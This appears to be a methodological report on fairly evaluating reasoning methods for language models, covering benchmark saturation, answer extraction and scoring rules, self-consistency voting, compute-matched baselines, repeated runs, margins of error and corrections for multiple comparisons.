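Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when its top models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score that seems achievable. To calculate their saturation index, they divide the score gap between the best and fifth-best models by the gap's standard error (how much it would vary by chance). If the result is *R*, the index is e^(−R²), which approaches 1 as the gap shrinks relative to its standard error. They rated 29 of 60 benchmarks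 as highly or very highly saturated, with an index of at least 0.7.

The index makes saturation fairly easy to find because Akhtar and colleagues replace the number of questions with its square root, to stop very large benchmarks from dominating. The 500 problems in MATH-500 therefore count as about 22. For the top three models in Vals AI's January 2026 ranking, which were 0.4 points apart, the index is above 0.99, compared with about 0.90 if all 500 problems are counted. MATH-500 is saturated on either calculation, but for a benchmark with wider gaps, the choice could affect whether it counts as saturated.

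Older benchmarks were somewhat more saturated, and larger ones were less saturated. Keeping the test questions private made no clear difference, although only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. Using open-ended answers did not reduce saturation either.

Benchmarks can saturate quickly. Deveci and Ataman examined 52 benchmarks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had used, and found that models had passed 80% on 27 of them. Of the other 25, 15 dated from 2025 and 8 from 2024.

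For testing a method, the baseline of the model under test matters more than the leading models' scores. It makes sense to replace a benchmark in any of these cases:

- The room above the baseline, after subtracting known faulty questions, is less than about twice the smallest gain worth detecting.
- The baseline is close to guessing, so the questions may be too hard for the method to help.
- There is good evidence that the model has memorized the answers.

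A replacement should match the old benchmark on the properties in the first table, apart from difficulty. Otherwise, a change in the gain could come from a new answer type or longer texts. The replacement should also cover a wide range of difficulty. Epoch AI points out that a benchmark saturates quickly when a small rise in general capability produces a large rise in score.

Keeping only the questions that the baseline got wrong favors the method, because some of those mistakes were due to chance and would disappear if the same model tried again. Selecting questions that a different model finds hard avoids most of this bias.

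### Harder candidates

For mathematics, Zhang, Liu and colleagues list OlympiadBench, Omni-MATH and FrontierMath among the advanced benchmarks. Any fixed set may already be too easy for the strongest models, so an evaluator should run the baseline on a small sample before choosing one. Generated problems are safer because their difficulty can be adjusted. When Stojanovski and colleagues switched from easy to hard settings, o3-mini's accuracy fell by 33.1 points in geometry and 25.6 on algorithmic tasks. These results are from 2025, so current models may need harder settings.

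StrategyQA is harder to replace. Deveci and Ataman found that the three developers had adopted no new commonsense benchmarks after 2023. The elementary questions that Kelly and colleagues published in November 2026 are a partial substitute. The best models averaged only 85.8% on them when they had to be right every time, but most of the mistakes involved images, so the text questions leave less room for improvement than that score suggests. MuSiQue is another option for smaller models, though using it would change the answer type to short answers.

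Models still have plenty of room to improve in law, since the best pass rate on Vals AI's test of complete legal tasks was only about 27% in October 2026. But that test also adds long documents and file tools, so it works better as an additional task family than as a harder replacement for LegalBench. A closer replacement would be the LegalBench tasks on which other models score lowest.

### How broad the set should be

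Similar benchmarks are enough to test a narrow claim. If a checker is meant to catch arithmetic errors in school mathematics, testing it on a legal benchmark won't show whether it works, and the money would be better spent on more arithmetic problems.

Testing on many benchmarks is also expensive. Liang and colleagues needed 4,939 runs to test 30 models on 42 scenarios, which used $38,001 in fees for commercial models and about 19,500 hours of GPU time for open ones. Testing one method on one model costs far less, but the cost rises steeply if the method samples 100 solutions per question.

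With a fixed budget, each extra benchmark leaves fewer questions for the others. If a model's accuracy is around 70%, its score on 1,000 questions has a standard error of about 1.4 points. Spreading 4,000 questions over 20 benchmarks rather than four gives each one 200 questions and raises the standard error to 3.2 points. A real gain of 3 points would then be hard to distinguish from chance on any single benchmark.

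For a claim about reasoning in general, a few very different task families are better than either extreme. The evaluator can keep the evaluation manageable by sampling from the larger benchmarks, as Desai and colleagues did when they capped each one at 1,000 questions. Sampling matters most for LegalBench, whose roughly 91,000 questions would make up about 96% of a set that also contained GSM8K, MATH-500 and the labelled StrategyQA questions. A reasonable starting set is one mathematics benchmark, StrategyQA, a sample of LegalBench drawn from all its types of reasoning, and a fourth family chosen because the method seems likely to fail there.

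## Scoring numbers, expressions, yes/no answers and legal labels

A test set with several answer types needs several scoring rules. A program that can match 6 with 6.00 can't tell whether two algebraic expressions are equal, or whether a paragraph-long answer means yes. Each rule leads to different scoring errors, and these can raise a method's score even when the method hasn't improved the model's reasoning.

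### Finding the final number

A GSM8K solution contains many numbers, so the extractor has to pick out the answer. Some extractors take the number after an agreed marker, and others take the last number in the completion. The scoring program then removes dollar signs, commas and trailing zeros. Under exact match, the answer is correct only if the result is identical to the reference.

In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) had Qwen3-8B solve the GSM8K test problems once, then scored the same completions with three extractors.

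| What the extractor takes | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The last number in the completion | 90.37% |
| The number after the marker | 87.87% |
| A number after a phrase such as "answer is", or after an equals sign | 54.59% |

The third extractor often picked up a number from the middle of the working. The marker rule missed some completions in which the model kept writing after the marker or gave its final value later. The last-number rule did best here, but if the completion for the problem about Beth's cookies ended with "each person eats 6 of the 96 cookies", it would extract 96 instead of 6.

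Number formats also vary between languages. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) describes an extractor for translated grade-school problems that treats every full stop as a decimal point and drops the zeros after it. In German, 1.000 means one thousand, but this extractor would read it as 1.

### Testing whether expressions are equal

For MATH, the scoring program has to recognise that 1/2, 0.5 and 2/4 are the same answer. A computer algebra system can do this by subtracting one expression from the other and checking whether the result simplifies to zero. For example, (2 + √2)/4 and 1/2 + √2/4 are written differently, but subtracting one from the other gives zero.

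This test sometimes accepts answers it should reject. If a problem asks for the simplest form of √50, the answer is 5√2, but a model that repeated √50 would also pass.

Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tried several published scoring programs in *Skywork-Math* and found that accuracy on MATH could differ by up to 5 points between them. They chose a strict program that almost never accepted a wrong answer but rejected many right ones. It rejected the answer "24%" when the reference was "0.24", and "√3, √2" when the reference was "√2, √3". It also rejected "The value of x is 2" because it required the words "The answer is".

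Zeng and colleagues trained their own models to use those words. They couldn't train GPT-4-Turbo to do so, so they scored it by a different rule, which makes its score hard to compare with the others.

### Reading yes/no answers and labels

Searching a whole completion for the word "yes" is unreliable. A model might write, "Yes, astronomers can detect helium in the Sun's spectrum, but nobody can see the gas, so the answer is no." A safer extractor takes only the word after "the answer is" and counts "it depends" as unanswered.

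Multiple-choice questions have the same problem. *Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (2025) applied five extraction rules to five reasoning models and found that the choice of rule significantly affected their scores. Some evaluators avoid extraction by comparing the probabilities that the model assigns to the letters A, B, C and D. Verma scored one model on MMLU in four ways. Three gave scores between 75.2% and 77.2%, but the fourth gave 21.1%, which is worse than guessing. The fourth method looked for the letter at the start of the response, but the chat format didn't reliably put it there. A reasoning method that makes the model write out steps before its answer would cause the same failure.

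In LegalBench, the model usually has to produce one of a task's labels, such as "UCC" for the Uniform Commercial Code. The extractor needs a list of acceptable variants, or a model that writes the full name will score zero. For classification tasks, Guha and colleagues ended each completion at the first line break. Anyone testing chain-of-thought prompting would have to remove that limit, because it might cut the model off before it finishes its steps.

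Plain accuracy can mislead when one label is much more common than another. Suppose the right answer is "no" for 90 contract clauses and "yes" for 10. A program that always answers "no" has an accuracy of 90%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on each label, which here is (100% + 0%)/2 = 50%.

Incite-7B-Base gave the same answer to every question in 9 of the 17 issue-spotting tasks in LegalBench, and averaged 50.1% on issue-spotting. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian & International Open-source LLMs* (Sassella, Chizzola and colleagues, 2026) reports an even clearer case from a test of whether models use software tools correctly. Minerva-7B scored 99.9% when the right response was to use no tool and 0% when it had to use one.

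A method can also raise accuracy just by making the common answer more likely. Suppose the correct answer is "no" for 90% of clauses, and a model gets 80% of both the "yes" and "no" clauses right. With the method, it says "no" more often, so it gets 95% of the "no" clauses right but only 40% of the "yes" clauses. Accuracy rises from 80% to 89.5%, while balanced accuracy falls from 80% to 67.5%.

### Several labels and free text

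A few LegalBench questions have more than one correct label. In one task, the model reads about the sale of a company's assets and lists the legal grounds on which the buyer might become liable for the seller's debts. If the reference lists two grounds and the model lists both plus a wrong one, exact match scores the answer as zero.

F1 gives partial credit. It combines precision, the share of the model's labels that are right (2/3), with recall, the share of the right labels that the model found (2/2):

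F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.8

When a model writes labels in its own words, F1 depends heavily on what counts as a match. *Diagnosing the Limits of Large Language Models for Structured Scientific Evidence Extraction* (2026) reports an average F1 on open-ended extraction tasks of 20.7 out of 100 with strict matching, 42.7 with medium and 71.3 with lenient. A method that only made a model copy the source's wording more closely could greatly raise the strict score.

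Longer answers need a grader. Human grading, which LegalBench uses for its rule-application tasks, is slow. Many evaluators instead use a language model, or a smaller model trained to compare answers with a reference, as *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) proposes. The evaluator should hide from the grader which answers came from the method, and check some of a model's grades against a person's.

### How scoring can create or hide a gain

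Suppose a scoring program rejects a share *m* of the right answers and accepts a share *f* of the wrong ones. If the true accuracy is *a*, the measured accuracy is *a*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *a*)*f*. If *m* and *f* are the same for the method and the baseline, the measured gain is the true gain multiplied by (1 − *m* − *f*). With *m* at 10% and *f* at 5%, a true gain of 10 points is measured as 8.5 points.

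Unequal error rates are more dangerous because they can make a method appear to beat the baseline when it doesn't. If both get 80% of the questions right, but the scoring program rejects 10% of the baseline's right answers and only 2% of the method's, the baseline will score 72% and the method 78.4%.

Yu and colleagues scored several methods on MATH-500 with both a strict program, which required a standard answer format, and a flexible one, which accepted equivalent expressions. These are their results for Ouro-1.4B:

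| Method | Flexible scoring | Strict scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 50.2% | 34.6% |
| MTI | 54.2% | 22.6% |
| LoopCD | 51.4% | 37.4% |

MTI, which adjusts the model's output wherever the model is uncertain about the next word, gained 4 points under flexible scoring and lost 12 under strict scoring. It probably helped the model find answers but made it worse at presenting them. LoopCD, the method Yu and colleagues propose, gained under both, although its 1.2-point gain under flexible scoring amounts to only six problems.

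The flexible score is more relevant to a claim about reasoning, provided the program rarely accepts wrong answers. The strict score matters to anyone who wants to feed the answers into other software. Sassella and colleagues recommend reporting both, to separate reasoning from compliance with the format.

Bad formatting can make a model score far below its ability. Vicuna-7B scored 3.9% on LegalBench issue-spotting, where random yes/no answers would score about 50%. Guha and colleagues attribute the Vicuna models' low scores to malformed outputs, such as blank spaces and random characters. A method that got Vicuna-7B to write "yes" or "no" at random would gain about 46 points. Any score well below the guessing level is a reason to inspect the completions before drawing conclusions about reasoning.

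### Checking the extractor

The evaluator should choose one extractor for both the method and the baseline before seeing the results. It should accept the formats that both tend to produce. After that, the most useful figure to report is the share of completions the extractor could not parse, given separately for the method and the baseline on each benchmark.

The share of answers that an extractor fails to parse can vary widely for a single model. *BERT-as-a-Judge* reports that an extractor failed on 5.2% of a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model's answers to a set of easy science questions, but on 47.4% of its answers to MMLU Pro. If an evaluation omits these failure rates, readers could mistake a parsing problem on one benchmark for a method's failure to work on another kind of task.

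Evaluators also differ in how they score unparseable answers. Many count them as wrong, but *ABCD* (2026) replaces them with a random choice, and *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) leaves them out. Suppose 10% of a method's yes/no answers are unparseable and 80% of the rest are right. The method scores 72% if unparseable answers count as wrong, 77% if they are replaced with random choices, and 80% if they are left out. Counting them as wrong is safest, because leaving them out raises the score of a method that fails to answer hard questions.

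It is also worth reading a sample of the failures, because they have several causes:

- **The format was unexpected.** The answer is there, and a better extractor would find it.
- **The model didn't settle on an answer.** In a manual check of 500 responses, *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* found that 47% of the parsing failures contained several contradictory answers.
- **The completion was too long.** With a limit of 256 tokens (words or parts of words), 59.2% of Qwen3-8B's GSM8K solutions in Verma's test ended before they were complete, and accuracy was 51.55%. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, it was 93.18%.
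- **The answer was wrong anyway.** When Sassella and colleagues read unparsed answers to hard competition problems, they found that the vast majority were wrong.

A second, more lenient extractor can help sort these cases. *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (2026) uses one only for diagnosis, so the answers it recovers do not change the score. The evaluator should read some of the accepted answers too, since an extractor can pick up the right number by accident.

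### Correcting for guessing

Random guessing scores about 50% on yes/no questions, 25% on questions with four options and almost nothing on questions with numerical answers. To put these on a common scale, evaluators can convert accuracy *a* to

(*a* − *c*)/(1 − *c*),

where *c* is the accuracy of guessing. A corrected score of 0 means the model did no better than guessing, and 1 means it got everything right.

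| Answer type | Guessing level | 70% becomes | 80% becomes | Corrected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no, balanced | 50% | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Four options | 25% | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.13 |
| Number | about 0% | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.10 |

Like the earlier estimate for StrategyQA, the correction assumes that a model either can answer a question or picks at random. Models often do neither, since they may rule out two of four options or repeat a common misconception that makes them score below chance.

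The evaluator also has to state the value of *c*. On the StrategyQA test set, tossing a coin scores 50%, but always answering no scores 53.9%. Balanced accuracy avoids this problem, because both strategies score 50% on a yes/no task.

The correction enlarges the random error by the same factor as the gain, so it does not make the gain more certain. It's best to report both the corrected and original scores, since readers will want to know how often the model was right.

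### Why voting depends on the answer type

Even with perfect scoring, the answer type can change how well a method works. Self-consistency, which takes a vote among sampled solutions, is the clearest example. Suppose a model answers a question five times and has a 40% chance of being right each time. On a yes/no question, the vote is right only if at least three of the five answers are right. The chance of that is

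10 × 0.4³ × 0.6² + 5 × 0.4⁴ × 0.6 + 0.4⁵ ≈ 0.32.

In this example, voting among five solutions reduces the chance of a right answer from 40% to 32%. If the answer is a number and every wrong solution gives a different one, the right answer needs only two votes to win. The chance of at least two right solutions is 66%. Another 26% of the time, exactly one solution is right and all five answers differ, so a random choice among them is right one time in five. Voting therefore gives the right answer about 71% of the time.

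| Possible wrong answers | Chance that the vote is right |
|---|---|
| One (yes/no) | 32% |
| Three, equally likely | 51% |
| A different one every time | 71% |

For this reason, *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) calls the two-answer case the worst one for voting. It also notes that an answer the model gives only 20% of the time can win if the other answers all differ from one another.

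These calculations assume that the five answers are independent and that each has the same 40% chance of being right. Those assumptions are reasonable for separate samples from one model on one question, but not for a whole benchmark on which the model averages 40%. If the model always got the same 40% of the questions right and always missed the rest, its score would stay at 40% after voting.

Voting improves accuracy on some questions and lowers it on others. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, drew 64 answers from two small models to each of 198 hard, four-option science questions. Compared with a single answer, voting lowered the chance of being right on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama 3 8B. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because the gains on the other questions were larger. *Decomposing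 Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) also finds that voting helps on easy questions and has no effect or hurts on hard ones.

Voting can fail on numbers and expressions too. In *When Self-Consistency Hurts*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared a majority vote over five answers with a single answer for two models of at most a billion parameters, each in a standard and a compressed version. Voting changed scores by +1.5 to +7 points on GSM8K and by −3 to +5.5 on MATH-500. In the one case where voting lowered the score, it corrected 4% of the answers and made 7% wrong that had been right.

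The standard version of Qwen-2.5-0.5B gave an average of 3.8 different answers in five attempts, so two matching wrong answers were often enough to win the vote. When voting replaced a right answer with a wrong one, the right answer was among the five samples in 42–67% of cases, depending on the model.

*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) was the first large test of self-consistency and covered several kinds of task. It compared a vote among 40 solutions with a single solution in which the model always chose the most likely next token. The table shows the paper's results for PaLM-540B and also gives the gain after correction for guessing, which was added for this report. AQuA contains algebra problems with five options. In the letters task, the model joins the last letters of four words.

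| Benchmark | Answer type | One solution | Vote | Gain | Corrected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Number | 56.5% | 74.4% | +17.9 | +0.18 |
| AQuA | Five options | 35.8% | 48.3% | +12.5 | +0.16 |
| StrategyQA | Yes/no | 75.3% | 81.6% | +6.3 | +0.13 |
| CommonsenseQA | Five options | 79.0% | 80.7% | +1.7 | +0.02 |
| Letters | Short text | 65.8% | 70.8% | +5.0 | +0.05 |
| Coin flips | Yes/no | 88.2% | 91.2% | +3.0 | +0.06 |

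The raw gain on GSM8K is almost three times the gain on StrategyQA, but the corrected gains are much closer. Answer type can't explain the whole pattern. AQuA and CommonsenseQA both have five options, yet voting helped far more on AQuA, where the model had more room to improve. The letters task has many possible wrong answers, but its gain was small.

The effect of answer type is clearer in a weaker model. With one generated solution per problem, UL2-20B solved only 4.1% of GSM8K, and voting raised this to 7.3%. On coin flips it scored 50.4%, about the same as guessing, and voting raised this by 0.1 percentage points.

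Voting also makes the extractor part of the method. If five solutions to a MATH problem end in 1/2, 0.5, 50%, 2 and 2, a program that compares text will choose 2, while one that recognises equal values will choose 1/2. An evaluator who improves the extractor therefore has to rerun the vote.

Wang and colleagues did not test legal tasks. Most LegalBench tasks have yes/no answers, so voting should raise accuracy on clauses the model usually classifies correctly and lower it on those it usually gets wrong.

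## Running a fair comparison on each benchmark

In a fair comparison, the method is the only thing that differs between the two runs. The evaluator fixes the settings, develops the method on questions outside the test, and then freezes it. The method and the baseline then answer the same test questions several times. Testing whether the difference is larger than chance would produce is worthwhile only after these steps.

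### Fixing the settings

A model's name can stay the same while the model behind it changes. Kelly and colleagues left Gemini 3.5 Flash out of their test of elementary questions because requests for it had started going to its successor, Gemini 3.6 Flash. If an evaluator ran the baseline before such a switch and the method after it, they would be comparing two different models. Rerunning part of the baseline at the end can reveal the problem, but it is safer to record the exact version and do both runs within a few days of each other.

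A comparison is unfair when a researcher puts much more work into the method's prompt than into the baseline's. In *ReasonBENCH*, Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4.1 Nano on six tasks with the original prompts and answer extractors, then with clearer ones. The average score rose from 10.6% to 31.3% for direct answering and from 27.6% to 39.8% for chain-of-thought prompting, so the advantage of chain-of-thought fell from 17.0 points to 8.5. Improving only the chain-of-thought side would have widened it to 29.2 points, and improving only direct answering would have left chain-of-thought 3.7 points behind. A baseline may have been neglected if many of its answers cannot be parsed or if it scores far below other published results for the same model.

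Sampling settings also affect the comparison, especially temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each token. At temperature 0, it picks the most likely token. Mirzaei (2026, *Sample More, Reflect Less*) tested Qwen2.5-3B on 150 MATH-500 problems with ordinary chain-of-thought prompting. The model scored 61.3% at temperature 0 and 55.7% at 0.7. Some of that difference may be chance, but a method run at 0 could appear to beat a baseline run at 0.7 by 5.6 points even if the method itself had no effect. The evaluator can check for this by running the plain baseline at the method's temperature.

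The last setting is the token limit. In a debate between copies of a model, the transcript grows every round. Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, found that some transcripts filled the context window, the maximum amount of text the model can handle at once. The models then returned empty answers, which counted as wrong. Debate at first scored 1.84 points below a simple vote, but when they reran the affected tests with a larger window, the gap was 0.06 points. In one case, the larger window raised accuracy from 24% to 82%. A higher share of empty or unfinished completions from the method than from the baseline is a sign of this problem.

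### Developing on separate questions

A researcher who tries many prompts on the test questions and reports the best one will overstate the gain. If 20 prompts are equally good and each one's score varies independently by chance with a standard deviation of 1.4 points, the highest score will on average be about 2.6 points above the true accuracy. That advantage disappears on new questions, which is how the mistake is usually discovered. Using different settings for each benchmark without explaining the choice is a warning sign.

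GSM8K and MATH have thousands of training problems that an evaluator can use for development. For StrategyQA and LegalBench, the evaluator may have to set aside some of the labelled questions. *Think More or Read More?* (2026) does this even with GSM8K and MATH-500, using the first 40% of 500 questions for calibration and the other 60% for evaluation. This leaves fewer questions for the test. A random split would be safer than taking the first 40%, in case the questions are ordered in some way.

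Freezing the method means writing down the prompts, the number of samples, the extractor and the planned analysis before looking at any test results. If a bug turns up later, the evaluator should fix it for both sides of the comparison and rerun both. Mirzaei fixed settings such as the number of revision rounds in advance and used them on both benchmarks, but acknowledged that this may not show each method at its best. That trade-off seems right for testing a claim that a method works in general, since someone facing a new kind of task won't have its answers to tune on.

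A frozen method can still fail to do what its name suggests. Reflexion asks a model to judge its own answer and try again if it judges the answer wrong. In Mirzaei's tests, Qwen2.5-1.5B judged itself correct on every question, so it never tried again. Reflexion still scored 74.0% on GSM8K, compared with 72.0% for chain-of-thought prompting, and a reader who saw only the scores might have credited the 2-point difference to reflection. The evaluator should log how often each part of a method runs.

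### Equal computing budgets

Many methods make a model write much more text, which often raises accuracy by itself. If a method makes ten model calls per question, its baseline should also get ten. The simplest such baseline samples ten answers and takes a majority vote. A single-answer baseline is still worth reporting because it shows what a user would gain by switching to the method, but it can't show whether the gain comes from the method's idea or from the extra text.

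Ferreira and colleagues tested this on 23 small and medium-sized models. Three copies of a model debated for three rounds, producing nine answers, so the equal-budget baseline was a vote among nine independent answers. The table shows average accuracy on 100 questions from each benchmark.

| Benchmark | One answer | Debate | Vote among nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% |
| MMLU | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
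| CommonsenseQA | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% |

Debate scored 3.3 points higher than a single answer on GSM8K, but its 0.2-point lead over a vote among nine answers was indistinguishable from zero. On CommonsenseQA, debate scored 5.7 points higher than a single answer but 2.3 points lower than the nine-answer vote.

Counting calls matches compute only roughly. The debates and the votes generated about the same number of tokens, but the debates used 3.4 times as many in total because each copy read what the others had written. Mirzaei matched generated tokens instead, sampling 16 solutions to each question to estimate the accuracy and token use of votes of different sizes. This gives a curve of accuracy against generated tokens, so each method can be compared with a vote that generates the same number.

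Mirzaei compared seven methods with a vote that used the same amount of compute. No method reliably beat the vote in any of 36 comparisons, and in ten the method did reliably worse. On GSM8K with Qwen2.5-1.5B, debate scored 2 points above a single chain of thought but 5.2 points below the vote.

One of Mirzaei's comparisons needs no budget matching because both methods use the same eight solutions. In Best-of-N, the model writes eight solutions and then selects one as the best. Mirzaei compared that selection with the most common answer among the eight. For Qwen2.5-3B on MATH-500, the model's selection was right 52.0% of the time and the most common answer 69.3%. For the 7-billion-parameter version, the difference was too small to distinguish from zero.

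Some methods keep an advantage when the baseline gets the same number of calls. *MADIAVE* (2025) tests debate on inferring attributes that the input only implies. A single answer scored 85.68%. With ten calls each, a majority vote scored 86.69% and debate scored 87.91%. Debate's advantage was 2.2 points over the single answer and 1.2 points over the majority vote.

A vote doesn't work for free-text answers, and it is a weak baseline for hard yes/no questions. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025) points out that a strong model's answers to easy questions are nearly identical, so extra samples add almost nothing. In these cases the baseline should use its budget differently, for example by reasoning for longer or revising its own answer. *The Cost of Consensus* used revision as a control on GSM8K-Hard. With Llama 3.1 8B, debate scored 39.3% and copies of the model revising their own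 answers alone scored 41.0%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

### Repeating the run

A model may give different answers to the same question even when every setting is fixed. Potatmitis and colleagues ran each of their configurations 30 times. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, the best strategy outscored its closest rival in only 77% of head-to-head runs, so someone who ran each strategy once would often have picked the wrong one. Their HotpotQA test had just 100 questions, and scores on a larger test, such as all of GSM8K, should vary less from run to run.

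Scores varied about as much at temperature 0 as at 0.7, perhaps because of how providers process requests in batches. But more runs narrowed the typical 95% confidence interval for a strategy, from about 5 points wide after 3 runs to 2.3 after 10 and 1.7 after 30, so most of the benefit came from the first ten.

Asking a model each question several times reduces only part of the uncertainty in its score. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) distinguishes prediction noise, which comes from the model's varying answers, from data noise, which comes from testing on one set of questions rather than another. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) gives an example in which the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. Asking each question twice instead of once reduces the variance of the score by a third, and asking it four times reduces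 the variance by half, but no number of repeats can reduce it by more than two-thirds.

An evaluator who runs 500 questions four times and treats the results as answers to 2,000 different questions will report a margin of error that is too small. The mistake is easy to spot when the calculation uses more questions than the benchmark contains. The correct approach is to average the repeated scores for each question and calculate the margin of error from the 500 averages.

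Repeated attempts can also show how consistent a method is. The best models in the test by Kelly and colleagues fell from 96–98% on one try to an average of 86% when all four attempts at each variant had to be right. The researchers estimated the 86% figure from six attempts per prompt. If a model got five of the six right, 5 of the 15 possible sets of four attempts were all correct, so the prompt scored one-third.

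Small differences in accuracy became large differences in consistency, the share of prompts a model got right on every attempt. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra in accuracy and 29.4 points behind in consistency. Astra's accuracy was 97.8% and its consistency was 92.4%. If its errors had been spread randomly over the attempts, its consistency would have been about 70%, so its failures must have been concentrated on a few prompts.

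On average across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall in consistency came from prompts a model failed all six times, and the rest came from prompts it sometimes got right.

A consistency score is useful when accuracy is already too high to show a gain. Gemini 4 Carbon's consistency rose from 63.1% to 80.5% with more reasoning effort. The increase was 42.4 points on mathematical and algorithmic prompts and 3.1 points on visual ones.

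### Margins of error

A benchmark score is an estimate of how well a model would do on all questions of that kind. If the accuracy is *p* and the test has *n* questions, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

| Test | Questions | Accuracy | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 95% | ±1.2 points |
| StrategyQA, labelled questions | 2,290 | 80% | ±1.6 points |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 90% | ±2.6 points |
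| One small LegalBench task | 50 | 80% | ±11 points |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many questions. On the legal task, each question is worth 2 points, so a 4-point gain on that task alone is a difference of only two questions, which is very weak evidence of an improvement.

The margin-of-error formula is unreliable when a score is close to 0% or 100%. For a model that gets all 50 questions right, it gives a margin of zero, which can't be correct. The Wilson interval handles extreme scores better and gives a range of about 93% to 100%.

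The formula also assumes that the questions are independent. Miller's example is MGSM, which has the same grade-school problems in several languages. A model that fails a problem in one language will often fail it in another. Allowing for this raised the standard error on MGSM from 0.86 to 1.62 points, and tripled it on a reading test with many questions per passage. The same issue can arise in LegalBench when several clauses come from one contract, or in any test that uses several rewordings of one problem. The remedy is to treat each group of related questions as the unit when calculating the margin.

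*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that the standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40% to 60% too small.

### Testing the difference

The margins above apply to single scores. Using them to judge a gain discards information, because the method and the baseline answer the same questions and will both get most of the easy ones right. Only the questions that one gets right and the other gets wrong help determine which is better, and McNemar's test uses just those questions.

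Suppose that, on 500 questions, a method fixes 30 that the baseline got wrong and breaks 18 that it got right. The gain is 12 questions, or 2.4 points. If the method made no real difference, each of the 48 changed questions would be equally likely to be a fix or a break, like 48 tosses of a coin. The difference between heads and tails in *N* tosses has a standard deviation of √*N*, so

*z* = (30 − 18)/√48 = 1.73.

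By convention, a result is statistically significant if *z* is above 1.96 or below −1.96, which happens by chance 5% of the time. This result is inconclusive, because the 95% interval for the gain runs from about −0.3 to +5.1 points. The method might do nothing or be very useful.

At the same rates on 2,000 questions, the method would fix 120 and break 72, and *z* would be 48/√192 = 3.46. The gain would still be 2.4 points, but the interval would be about 1.0 to 3.8. An evaluator would need about 1,300 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain like this. The GSM8K test set is just large enough, but MATH-500 is too small.

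Pairing the results by question makes the margin of error much smaller. If the baseline scored 80% in the 500-question example, treating the two scores as if they came from separate sets of questions would give the gain a margin of 4.8 points instead of 2.7. An evaluator who has only published averages has to use the larger margin, so it is worth saving the result for every question.

*Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses a slightly more cautious version of the test, which subtracts 1 from the difference before dividing. This would lower the first *z* from 1.73 to 1.59. With fewer than about 25 changed questions, calculating the coin-toss probabilities exactly is better. If each question has several repeats, the evaluator can subtract the baseline's average from the method's on every question. The standard error of the gain is then the standard deviation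 of those differences divided by √*n*.

Researchers often report a *p*-value, the probability of a gap in scores at least as large as the one observed if the models were equally good. In *DRBENCHER* (2026), which tests whether models can look up facts and calculate with them, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 20.1% and Gemini Flash 18.4% on 268 questions. The *p*-value was 0.243, so equally good models would differ by at least this much about a quarter of the time.

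Such a result doesn't prove that two methods are equally good, because the evidence may be too weak to show a difference. Mirzaei estimates that a test of 150 questions could reliably detect only differences of at least about five or six points, and most of the gains researchers argue about are smaller than that.

### Correcting for many comparisons

If an evaluator tests a useless method on four benchmarks at the 5% significance level, the chance of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. With enough models and benchmarks, at least one false positive is almost certain.

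Sprague and colleagues tested whether chain-of-thought prompting helped 14 models on 13 datasets outside mathematics and formal logic. That makes 182 comparisons, and at the usual threshold of 0.05, about nine would look significant by chance even if the prompting made no difference. They therefore used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, and counted a gain as significant only if its *p*-value was below 0.05/182 ≈ 0.00027.

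This standard is so strict that the 2,000-question result above, with a *p*-value of about 0.0005, would fail. The correction prevents false alarms but also leads researchers to miss some real gains.

Holm's method gives the same protection against false positives as the Bonferroni correction but misses fewer real differences. It compares the smallest *p*-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first *p*-value above its threshold. Suppose a reasoning method's *p*-values on four benchmarks are 0.004, 0.015, 0.03 and 0.20. With Bonferroni, the threshold for all four is 0.05/4 = 0.0125, so only 0.004 is significant. With Holm, 0.015 is also significant because its threshold is 0.05/3 ≈ 0.0167, but 0.03 is not because its threshold is 0.05/2 = 0.025, and testing stops there.

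Correcting for multiple comparisons can change a study's conclusions. In Mirzaei's 36 comparisons, 15 differences were significant before correction, including an apparent advantage for temperature 0 on MATH-500. After Holm's correction within each combination of model and benchmark, ten remained significant, all of them losses. Only two remained significant after correction across all 36. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested ways of giving confident answers more weight in a vote. Of 280 combinations of method, dataset and model, none beat a plain majority vote after correction.

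A correction for multiple comparisons has to count the ones that didn't work. If a researcher tests eight benchmarks and reports the best three, the correction has to cover all eight. Readers can rarely prove that a researcher left out results, but they should be suspicious when a paper reports different benchmarks for different models, or omits one that similar papers include.

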